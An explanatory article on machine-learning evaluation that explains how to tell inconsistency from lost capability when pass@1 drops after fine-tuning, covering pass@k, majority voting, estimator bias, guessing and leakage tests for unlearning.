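# Reduced pass@1 after supervised fine-tuning: telling inconsistent answers from lost capability

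## Sampling, fine-tuning and scoring a language model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example responses, making it more likely to produce responses like them. Developers use it to teach a format, a style or a way of reasoning. Where a program can check the answers, they usually track the effect with pass@1, which is how often a single response reaches the correct answer, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 can fall after SFT even when the examples are good solutions, and developers can't tell from the fall alone what has changed in the model.

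Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a case of this kind in *MEMENTO*. Their method trains a model to split its reasoning into blocks and write a short summary of each. Once a summary is written, the software hides the block and the model continues from the summaries. They applied the method to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and sampled 64 responses to each of the 30 problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The original model was right on 66.8% of single tries. Ordinary SFT on worked solutions from another reasoning model, without blocks or summaries, lowered that to 64.7%. Over a wider set of eleven competitions, the same training lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 49.2%. SFT in the new format lowered the AIME score to 57.3%. Yet when this last model answered each problem three times and only the most frequent answer counted, it matched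 the original's single-try accuracy. Given 64 tries, it found the right answer at least once on 27 of the 30 problems, compared with 26 for the original.

The lower score could mean that the model has lost capability and can no longer solve some problems it used to solve. It could also mean that the model has become less consistent, still solving much the same problems but on a smaller share of its tries. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the drop "reflects reduced consistency, not lost knowledge". Their comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned model works with its earlier reasoning hidden, while the original does not, and because a vote would probably have helped the original too. Both explanations can also be true at once. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a study of SFT on another model's answers, extra samples narrowed the gap to the original model but did not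 fully close it.

A developer's next step depends on the diagnosis. One who thinks the capability is gone will look for better training data or return to the model from before fine-tuning, while one who thinks the model has become inconsistent will keep it and either sample several responses per question and take a vote, or go on to reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the model on its own responses and rewards the correct ones. After Kontonis and colleagues tried RL on their summarizing model, its AIME score rose from 57.3% to 64.9%.

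RL does not always help this much. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model has to diagnose a failed training run. SFT nearly solved them. Sixty further steps of RL added 0.22 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The errors left after SFT were mostly identical from one sample to the next, and Sagtani and Garg think this left RL with nothing to learn from. They could have guessed that RL would add little by looking at repeated samples before the run.

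### How one problem gets many answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes how each token is chosen. The network uses the prompt and the tokens produced so far to compute a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

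A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If z(v) is the score of token v and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing v is

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the likeliest token.

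Sampling with temperature alone leaves every token some chance of being drawn, however implausible. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if each draw has a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, a response of 500 tokens almost certainly contains one, and the model then builds on it. Most samplers therefore exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. Kontonis and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 from at most the 20 most likely tokens, dropping the least likely ones once the rest covered 95% of the total probability. Every score in their tests depends on these settings as well as on the model.

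Greedy decoding is deterministic. It picks the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt yields the same response each time. This removes variation between responses, but the result need not be the model's most likely response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each full response has probability 0.30. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that full response has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and therefore misses the most likely response.

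Only the final answer to a math problem counts, and many different responses can end in the same answer. The model's answer distribution for a problem gives each answer the total probability of all the responses that end in it. An answer can therefore be the most likely one even if no single response that reaches it is especially likely.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, illustrate the point with a word problem about eggs. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each; how much does she earn a day? Nine eggs are left, so the answer is $18. A response can subtract three and then four, or add them first and subtract seven, and arrive at $18 either way. Mistakes scatter more. Here is an invented set of ten responses from one model to this prompt:

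| Final answer | What the reasoning did | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| $18 | Sold the nine eggs left over | 4 |
| $26 | Forgot the eggs used for baking | 3 |
| $14 | Priced the seven eggs she used | 2 |
| $24 | Forgot the eggs eaten at breakfast | 1 |

Based on ten samples, the model gets this problem right an estimated 40% of the time. Whether it "can" solve the problem depends on the definition of "can", which the scores below make explicit.

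### Training on given responses and on sampled ones

SFT starts from a collection of prompts, each with a response to imitate. The responses may come from people or, as in the AIME case, from another model. For every token in a response, training adjusts the network to make that token more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. Because every token supplies a correction, SFT takes less compute than RL and is more stable. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run of 313 steps in which the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. But that figure measures how well the model continues someone else's text. SFT never has the model write a full solution of its own and then checks the answer, so the model's answers can get worse even as it fits the examples better.

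RL with checked rewards starts from prompts and a program that can recognize a correct final answer. The model samples several responses to a prompt, and the program marks each one, say 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the tokens of the better responses more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each response with the others to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For the ten egg responses, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct response gets a weight of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all ten had been wrong, or all ten right, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

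Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, who introduced GRPO, show that the two kinds of training share one form. Both move the network's parameters in the direction

weight × ∇ log π(token | prompt, earlier tokens),

averaged over the tokens of a response. Here π is the probability that the model gives a token, and ∇ marks the change in parameters that would raise its logarithm fastest. In SFT the responses come from the data set and the weight is always 1. In GRPO they come from the model as it currently stands, and the weight depends on the reward and may be negative. So SFT can push a model toward responses that it would hardly ever have produced by itself, while RL can only reweight responses that turn up when the model samples.

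Developers usually run SFT before RL because RL needs some attempts to pass and others to fail. Verma's first RL run had a reward of zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet make an attempt that the checker would accept. For a search agent with the same problem, a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples was enough to produce both passing and failing attempts, so RL could begin. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT followed by RL as the current state of practice, often with a separate team in charge of each stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two SFT versions of the model, one for direct instructions and one for longer reasoning, each followed by its own RL run on automatically checked problems. Some developers repeat the two stages. DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, went through SFT, RL,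 a second round of SFT on the best outputs of the RL model, and RL again.

Under this division of labor, a drop in pass@1 after SFT is noticed before RL has started. The SFT team has to decide whether to hand the model over or start again, often using pass@1 as the available measure.

### Three scores for the same samples

Pass@1, or the success rate, is the probability that one sampled response to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Maj@k is the share of problems for which the most frequent final answer among k samples is correct.

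Four of the ten responses to the egg problem give the correct answer, $18, so pass@1 is 0.4. Pass@10 is 1 because $18 appears at least once. Maj@10 is also 1 because $18 received four votes, while the three wrong answers received three, two and one.

Suppose that before fine-tuning the same model had answered $18 seven times in ten. Pass@1 has dropped from 0.7 to 0.4, while pass@10 and maj@10 have not changed. This is a small example of the AIME pattern, and it looks like inconsistency. If none of the ten responses after fine-tuning had been $18, all three scores would be zero, which is what lost capability would look like in ten samples. In an intermediate case, with two responses of $18 and five of $26, pass@10 would still be 1 but maj@10 would be 0, because voting can help only when the correct answer is more common than every wrong one.

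A score should also be reported with its k and temperature. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. Low temperatures keep a single try close to the model's most likely output, while higher ones make a hundred tries more varied, and only one of those has to work for pass@100. Comparing two models at different temperatures can therefore show a difference in coverage that their training didn't cause.

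### Where the scores come from

Pass@k comes from research on program writing, where unit tests can decide whether code works. Chen and colleagues credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019), and made it prominent with Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had trained on public code. They also supplied the estimator now in common use, which corrects a bias in the simpler calculation. On 164 hand-written Python problems, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and about 70% with a hundred. Such an average can combine very different success rates. Three of the problems shown in the paper had rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten samples would all fail on the third problem about 95% of the time, and a tester might easily conclude that the model can't solve it.

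Chen and colleagues pointed out that pass@k assumes an oracle that already knows the tests and can pick out the sample that passes. A programmer who wants one suggestion from an autocomplete tool has no such oracle. Voting, which Wang and colleagues at Google proposed in 2022 under the name self-consistency, doesn't need one. It samples many chains of reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. That 17.9-point gain is over a single greedy response, not over the average of sampled responses that pass@1 now usually denotes. Voting only works if answers can match. Two correct solutions to the egg problem both end in 18, but two correct programs are seldom the same line for line.

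Shao and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter math model before and after RL that used rewards from a second network, which they had trained on judgments of correctness. RL raised maj@k but not pass@k. They interpreted this to mean that RL had increased the probability of correct responses the model could already produce, without improving its underlying abilities. Later results are more mixed. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL after SFT raised pass@1 on GSM8K and lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the same pretrained model, without SFT, raised both.

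## Coverage (pass@k) as a measure of capability

Kontonis and colleagues inferred partly from steady coverage that their fine-tuned model had kept its knowledge, and Shao and colleagues inferred from it that RL had added no new abilities. Both inferences treat coverage as a measure of what a model can do. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on a training method for reasoning models, does so explicitly, using pass@k at large k to find a model's "reasoning capability boundary". The argument is that greedy decoding and voting can both miss a correct solution that the model would produce on another try. That is true, but extra tries may also produce a correct answer for reasons that have little to do with ability.

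### The formula and its estimator

Let p be the success rate on one problem. If k responses are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's score is the average of this quantity over its problems. For the egg problem, with p = 0.4, two tries give 0.64, five give 0.92 and ten give 0.99. For the hardest of the three Codex problems, with p = 0.005, a hundred tries give only 0.39.

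Testers don't know p. They draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k from those two numbers. Suppose that n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5. The obvious method is to put c/n in place of p, which gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832. Chen and colleagues instead ask what would happen if one picked five of the ten samples at random, without putting any back. There are C(10,5) = 252 ways to pick five from ten. A pick fails only if all five come from the seven wrong samples, and there are C(7,5) = 21 ways to do that. The estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. In general it is

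1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and it equals 1 when there are fewer than k wrong samples.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. The probability that every sample in a given set of k fails is (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of all such sets in which every sample failed, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, even though the sets overlap.

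The plug-in formula is equivalent to putting each sample back after drawing it, so one wrong response can be counted several times among the five, which makes failure look too likely. If p is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832. The plug-in formula gives that figure when exactly three of ten samples are correct, but the count varies from test to test, and over many tests the estimates average only 0.760. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even when n was more than five times k. A model could therefore appear to improve just because someone drew more samples from it.

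Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses 256 samples and reports k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, since pass@1 and coverage at large k can move in opposite directions. At k = 256, k equals the number of samples n, so the estimate for each problem is 1 if any response was correct and 0 otherwise. The same is true of the AIME comparison by Kontonis and colleagues, which uses 64 samples and k = 64. A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts would count as solved in about 47% of such tests. Their result of 27 problems solved against 26 is good evidence that the two models have similar coverage, but no evidence that the fine-tuned one has more.

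### How a model can gain pass@1 and lose coverage

On a single problem, the model with the higher success rate also has the higher pass@k at every k. The order of two models can reverse only in the average over problems. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give an example with three problems:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, problem 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
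| Success rate, problem 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Success rate, problem 3 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| pass@1 | 0.601 | 0.500 |
| pass@2 | 0.662 | 0.750 |
| pass@256 | 0.845 | 1.000 |

Model A is better for anyone who gets one answer, but Model B is already ahead with two tries. Extra tries add little to A's chance of success on the problems it nearly always solves, and very little on the one it nearly always fails.

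Two models can also have the same pass@1 but different coverage. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, compare a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first has a pass@10 of 0.999, while the second stays at 0.5.

Dragoi and colleagues also work out which problems each score depends on. Let G(τ) be the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ, a measure they call Cover@τ. Then

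pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ,

with τ running from 0 to 1. For k = 1 all thresholds have equal weight. For k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.01. If fine-tuning lowers the success rate on one problem from 0.9 to 0.3, that problem's contribution to pass@1 drops by 0.6 and its pass@256 stays at practically 1. If the rate drops from 0.01 to 0.001, pass@1 hardly moves, but pass@256 for that problem falls from 0.92 to 0.23. A developer who sees lower pass@1 and steady pass@256 after SFT can conclude that few problems have sunk to very low success rates. How far the others have fallen is a separate matter, and pass@256 has almost nothing to do with it.

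### When a model counts as able to solve a problem

Unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, the correct answer to any problem has some chance of appearing, so pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. The statement "the model can produce the answer" is then true of every problem. To be informative, it must specify a minimum success rate.

Kim and colleagues set the minimum somewhere between 0.01 and 0.001. In practice, they sample 256 responses and treat a problem as outside the model's reach if none is correct. If p were 0.012 or more, 256 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.012)^256 is about 0.05, so they can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.012. Smaller samples give much weaker limits. If no response is correct, the same calculation gives an upper limit on p of 4.6% for 64 responses and 26% for ten. Ten wrong responses to the egg problem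 would therefore be weak evidence that the model had lost the ability to solve it.

Even with 256 samples, whether a problem counts as solved depends partly on chance. A problem with a success rate of 0.005 per sample yields no correct response in about 28% of tests, and one with a rate of 0.001 yields at least one in about 23%. If the rate is 0.005 both before and after fine-tuning, there is a 20% chance that the original model solves the problem in 256 tries and the fine-tuned model doesn't, and an equal chance of the reverse. A list of problems "lost" in fine-tuning will therefore include some whose success rate didn't change, so a tester should sample the listed problems again before concluding that the model has lost capability.

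The minimum is a convention, and a sensible choice depends on how many tries someone will make and how they ask. In a discussion of alignment, Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to perform the task by changing the prompt, fine-tuning it on a small amount of data, or using another technique that draws on abilities it already has. By that standard, low coverage with one prompt doesn't prove that the ability is missing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a pretrained model, leaves the competing model DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base out of its reasoning comparison because its scores stayed near zero in every setting tried. A mismatch between that model and the tests seems more likely than an inability to solve any of the problems. SFT can create similar mismatches by changing which format suits a model.

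### Guessing

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that picks at random has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@16 of 0.99. If we used pass@16 to measure capability, we would conclude that the model can answer nearly every question.

Dragoi and colleagues found a similar effect in problems without listed options. They used probability questions from OMEGA, a collection of generated math problems, and their test set had only 30 different answers. With 8,192 tries per question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered every question correctly at least once. On a harder set of probability questions, unlike those used in training, it also overtook the versions trained with RL once the number of tries was large. However, its lead depended on counting questions it rarely answered correctly. It did well when the minimum success rate for a question to count was just under 1%, but much worse when the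 minimum was 2.5%. Random guessing among 30 answers succeeds 3.3% of the time, so success rates this low are not evidence of reasoning.

Competition answers are harder to guess, but blind guessing can still matter when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct guess is 6% in 64 tries and 64% in 1,024. Blind guessing can therefore explain very little of the 27 problems in 64 tries, but it could seriously distort a comparison at k = 1,024. Models don't guess blindly, though. A model that has narrowed the answer to 20 candidates and picks among them at random will hit the right one within 64 tries about 96% of the time. Such a model knows something about the problem, but most people wouldn't say it can solve it.

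Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ at explicit thresholds. Averaged over five OMEGA tasks, the model before RL solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, and only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. A high threshold removes lucky guesses, but it also discards problems that the model solves properly only on rare occasions, such as the Codex problem with a success rate of 0.005. A program that passes several unit tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess, so even one success in 200 is evidence of capability there, whereas random guessing would do better than that on a test with 30 possible answers. Any threshold should be well above the success rate of guessing on the test in question.

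If guessing accounts for much of the coverage that untrained models gain at large k, they should gain less where guessing is hard, as it is in programming. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a test on recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, with 1,024 responses per problem. A 7-billion-parameter model after RL stayed about 10% ahead of the SFT model it started from at every k from 1 to 1,024. This fits the guessing explanation, but it is only one pair of models, and their training may differ from that of the models in math studies. Coverage on programming problems can also include false credit, since the same developers found training problems with tests so weak that incorrect programs passed them.

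### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A response to the egg problem might miscount the remaining eggs as eight and then write that 8 × 2 = 18. The checker accepts it because the final answer is correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such responses inflate the coverage of models that haven't gone through RL. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both the answer and the written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. It uses the usual estimator, but c is smaller because it excludes responses with faulty reasoning. If four of the ten egg responses reach $18, pass@5 is 0.976. If only one of those four has correct reasoning, CoT-Pass@5 is 0.5.

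Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it after RL. Under ordinary pass@k, the original model caught up as k grew and sometimes moved ahead. CoT-Pass@K overturned this result only on some benchmarks. The RL version kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to k = 1,024, but the difference was much less apparent on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the original model soon found sound solutions there. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

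The measure also depends on who judges the reasoning. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of solutions, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge each one several times and checked some of its verdicts themselves. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) had already found that open models were poor at spotting errors in intermediate steps. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) then tested this measure directly, using the original judging prompt and three judgments per solution, by corrupting the reasoning in some solutions and the final answer in others. Corrupting the reasoning barely changed how often the judges accepted a solution. Their verdicts depended mainly on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and the judge that Wen and colleagues had used passed most wrong answers as well.

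The audit reproduced a difference between CoT-Pass@K and pass@k for a Qwen2.5 base model, but the two measures were almost identical for newer models. One possible reading is that the older model often wrote an answer that didn't follow from its own reasoning, and the judges detected this inconsistency without following the mathematics. The objection to pass@k still holds, because Wen and colleagues read solutions with correct answers and found flawed reasoning in some of them. But how much such solutions inflate a coverage score is uncertain, and a developer can't correct for them by adding a weak judge. When the diagnosis depends on a short list of problems, a developer can still read the successful responses.

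### One method or many

Suppose two models each solve the egg problem 40% of the time. One always adds the seven eggs before subtracting them, while the other uses several methods. Their pass@k is the same at every k because the formula depends only on p and k. It would also be the same if one model's wrong answers were all $26 and the other's were all different, although that difference would greatly affect voting.

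Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, show that training can produce such differences in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 grade-school math problems in two ways, each with three random seeds. One was GRPO, and the other was SFT on the model's own shortest correct response out of eight tries at each problem. GRPO lowered the number of distinct final answers per problem by 1.3 on average, and the SFT method raised it by about 0.6. Coverage was nearly identical, at 0.914 and 0.910 for eight tries and 0.969 and 0.972 for 32.

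A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers, so its answers vary less. Rath and colleagues found that this explained most of the difference in the number of distinct answers. They therefore compared only correct solutions, measuring what share of their three-word sequences were distinct. The share was 0.436 after GRPO and 0.512 after the SFT method. Cutting the solutions to equal length made little difference. Different wording doesn't always mean a different method, and the experiment covers one small model. It could also have missed a difference in coverage of two or three percentage points.

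For someone who only wants the answer to this problem, two models with the same p are equally capable. They may differ if the task changes, for instance if a new version of the problem rules out the only method one of them uses. A claim that fine-tuning has preserved a model's range of methods therefore needs evidence about the solutions themselves and a comparison with the original model, before fine-tuning. On harder problems, the original model had the highest average score at every k, so GRPO's lead over the SFT method on one and two tries doesn't show that GRPO added anything. The original model's lead over the SFT version was statistically clear up to four tries, but its lead over the GRPO version was not statistically clear at any k.

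### Who can make use of extra tries

A high pass@k is most useful to someone who can make many attempts and easily recognize a correct one, as in formal mathematics. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that its model proves 50.0% of the statements in the MiniF2F benchmark on one try and 79.9% within 32. A proof checker verifies each step, so a user can run all 32 attempts and keep any proof that passes, and guessing or unsound reasoning doesn't raise the score.

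Most of the advantage of drawing many samples disappears without a checker. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a version of Codex they had trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose among 100 samples. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average token log-probability, it solved 44.5%, which recovers about a sixth of the gain. Someone who sees only one suggestion gets roughly the single-sample rate, so a fall in that rate after SFT is a real loss to them even if coverage hasn't changed.

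RL can reinforce correct answers that a model rarely gives today, which is one reason for developers who plan further training to test pretrained models by coverage. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports a pass@32 of 96.7% on the 2026 AIME, or 29 of the 30 problems, for both its own model and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. On HMMT, another competition, its own model scores 96.9% and the Qwen model scores 87.9%. Equal coverage can hide a considerable difference when both models are as close to the maximum as they are on AIME, so a comparison before and after SFT needs problems hard enough to leave some unsolved.

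### Unlearning and dangerous capabilities

Testers sometimes worry that a model will succeed even once. Unlearning, for example, is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private details or information useful for making weapons. Evaluators have mostly checked the result with one greedy response per question. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) drew 200 samples per question and estimated how much the most revealing of k responses would disclose. Their measure works like pass@k, except that a response can receive partial credit and a high score is bad.

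After an unlearning method called NPO was applied to a small Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, the model's leakage score was 0.206 for one response and 0.745 for the worst of 128. Much of this increase must come from guessing or from generic answers that happen to fit, because the score of a model that had never trained on those facts also rose, from 0.169 to 0.622. The 0.745 alone therefore doesn't show that the unlearned model still has most of the supposedly deleted facts. One question from a benchmark of news articles is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. The model that had never trained on the article also produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 tries.

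The difference between the two models is better evidence of remaining knowledge. It grows from 0.037 with one response to 0.123 with 128, so repeated sampling reveals evidence that a single response mostly misses. Leakage stayed almost flat as the number of samples grew when temperature and the sampler's probability cutoff were both 0.2, but it rose sharply when both were 1.0, which allows unlikely tokens through.

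*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) also finds that knowledge returns under repeated sampling. When the facts came from the model's original training, the best of 50 responses often scored above 0.80 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. On TOFU, the best scores were around 0.60. However, word overlap is a loose test because, as Reisizadeh and colleagues point out, a sentence about an invented author can match nearly every word of the reference and still get the one sensitive fact wrong.

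For hazardous knowledge, they used the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark. After unlearning with a method called RMU, the chance of at least one correct choice rose with the number of samples. This would happen even to a model with no knowledge, because each question has only four options. They therefore also asked for free-form answers and had a language model judge them. Leakage again rose with the number of samples when sampling was varied enough. This is stronger evidence, but they had no model for WMDP that had never seen the material, so the share of leakage due to guessing is unknown. A model unlearned with NPO showed no leakage, but it produced gibberish, so this result doesn't show successful unlearning.

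Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities should therefore sample about as many times as a determined user could, and run the same questions on a model known to lack the knowledge. They should also consider whether the user could recognize the right answer. Someone with 128 candidate bus routes doesn't know which is correct, while someone who can test each output may need only one success. If no sample succeeds, the test gives only an upper limit on the success rate. A model that succeeds once in 200 tries on average will have no successes in about 37% of 200-sample tests, but a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

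## Majority voting and the most frequent answer

Someone who can't recognize a correct answer has to pick one of the samples, and no selection method can score higher than pass@k. Majority voting picks the most frequent final answer, so it needs only more samples from the same model. Wang and colleagues contrast it with earlier methods that trained a second model to check or rank solutions. How well voting works depends on which wrong answers the model gives, and neither pass@1 nor pass@k measures that.

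### From samples to a winning answer

To take a majority vote on a problem, a tester draws k responses at a fixed temperature, and a program extracts the final answer from each. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Funnel of Thoughts*, found no final answer in 2.1% of the 115,200 responses they collected from six reasoning models. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, leave such responses out of the count.

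The program then merges answers that mean the same thing, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Without this step, a correct answer written in several forms could lose to a wrong answer written in only one. Strict matching causes a similar problem in grading. When Park and colleagues required answers to match the answer key character for character, Qwen3-14B scored 70.4% on MATH-500 with 32 votes. When they used software that compares mathematical expressions, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 98.4%. Most of that difference must come from the grading.

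Finally, the program counts the votes and returns the answer with the most. Despite the name, the winner doesn't need a majority, and on hard problems often has less than half the votes. If several answers tie for the lead, a common rule is to pick one at random. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) uses this rule in an exact formula for the vote's accuracy. For every possible set of vote counts, the formula multiplies the probability of those counts by the correct answer's chance of winning, which is 1/s if it shares the lead with s − 1 others and zero if it is behind. The sum of these products is maj@k.

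With random tie-breaking, voting over two responses is no more accurate than using a single response. If each response is independently correct with probability p, both are correct with probability p². Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), and the correct answer then wins the tie half the time. The total is p² + p(1 − p) = p. Voting therefore needs at least three responses to improve accuracy.

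### The limit of the vote

As k grows, the vote converges to the modal answer, the one the model is most likely to give. To see why, consider the correct answer's lead over one wrong answer, a. Each correct response adds 1 to the lead, each response of a subtracts 1, and any other response leaves it unchanged. If the correct answer has probability p and a has probability q(a), the lead changes by p − q(a) per sample on average.

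By the law of large numbers, the lead divided by k approaches p − q(a) as k grows. The lead therefore eventually stays positive if p is larger than q(a) and stays negative if p is smaller. If p is larger than the probability of every wrong answer, the correct answer eventually leads all of them at once, because responses have a maximum length and so there are only finitely many possible answers.

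On a single problem, maj@k therefore approaches 1 if the correct answer is the most probable one and 0 if a wrong answer is. If the correct answer ties with one wrong answer for the highest probability, maj@k approaches one half. Over a benchmark, it approaches the share of problems whose most probable answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick (2026) call the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. When the most probable answer is wrong but the correct one has some probability, more samples raise coverage toward 1 and lower the vote's accuracy toward 0.

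The proof assumes the samples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Bay and Yearick checked this assumption for a small Llama model by comparing five sessions on the same problems. Success rates varied between sessions by almost exactly as much as would be expected by chance, and the estimated correlation within a session was only 0.0007.

### How many samples a vote needs

The speed at which the vote settles depends mainly on the margin Δ, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, prove a bound for the case in which the margin is positive. If the model has M possible answers, then

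Pr(vote is wrong) ≤ (M − 1) exp(−kΔ²/2).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities is far from its expected value. For each wrong answer, the probability that it ties or beats the correct answer after k samples is at most exp(−kΔ²/2). Summing over the M − 1 wrong answers gives the bound. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) contains a similar argument. When the margin is negative, the same inequality implies that the correct answer wins or ties with probability at most exp(−kΔ²/2).

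To keep the chance of error below δ, it is enough to draw

k ≥ (2/Δ²) ln((M − 1)/δ)

samples. Suppose the ten egg responses reflect the model's true probabilities, so that $18 has 0.4, $26 has 0.3, and the margin is 0.1. With four possible answers and δ = 0.05, the bound calls for 819 samples. This is cautious, and a normal approximation suggests that about 190 would do. Still, that is a lot of samples for a word problem about eggs, and it takes only six to have a 95% chance of at least one correct response.

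The number of samples in the bound grows with 1/Δ². If fine-tuning lowers the margin Δ on a problem from 0.4 to 0.1, voting can still solve the problem but may need sixteen times as many samples. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that with a perfect checker, a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ is enough, because the correct answer has to appear only once.

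This helps explain a pattern in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Google's Minerva model. Voting stopped improving after fairly few samples, while pass@k continued to rise. The paper's "very rough estimate" is that 64 samples can reliably identify the leading answer only if it is ahead by about 0.25. A vote can still be useful below that threshold. On the egg problem, a vote over 64 samples would return $18 a little over 80% of the time.

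### Same success rate, opposite results

Suppose a model answers two problems correctly 40% of the time. On problem A, the other 60% is split evenly among four wrong answers, with 15% each. On problem B, it all goes to a single wrong answer. With random tie-breaking, the scores are:

| Samples | pass@k, either problem | maj@k, problem A | maj@k, problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
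| 3 | 0.784 | 0.460 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.922 | 0.549 | 0.317 |
| 40 | 1.000 | about 0.95 | about 0.10 |

Pass@k is the same for both problems, but voting with 40 samples nearly always solves A and nearly always fails on B. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026), which adapts a model's training to how its samples will be used, makes the general point that the correct answer must get more votes than each individual wrong answer, so the result depends on the full answer distribution and not on p alone.

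Majority voting makes a model return its most frequent answer more consistently. If that answer is correct but appears in only 40% of responses, voting can bring accuracy close to 100%, but voting lowers accuracy when the correct answer is only the second most frequent. People sometimes describe voting as a way to recover a correct answer that a model produces only occasionally, but on problem B voting discards the correct answer even though almost any set of ten samples contains it.

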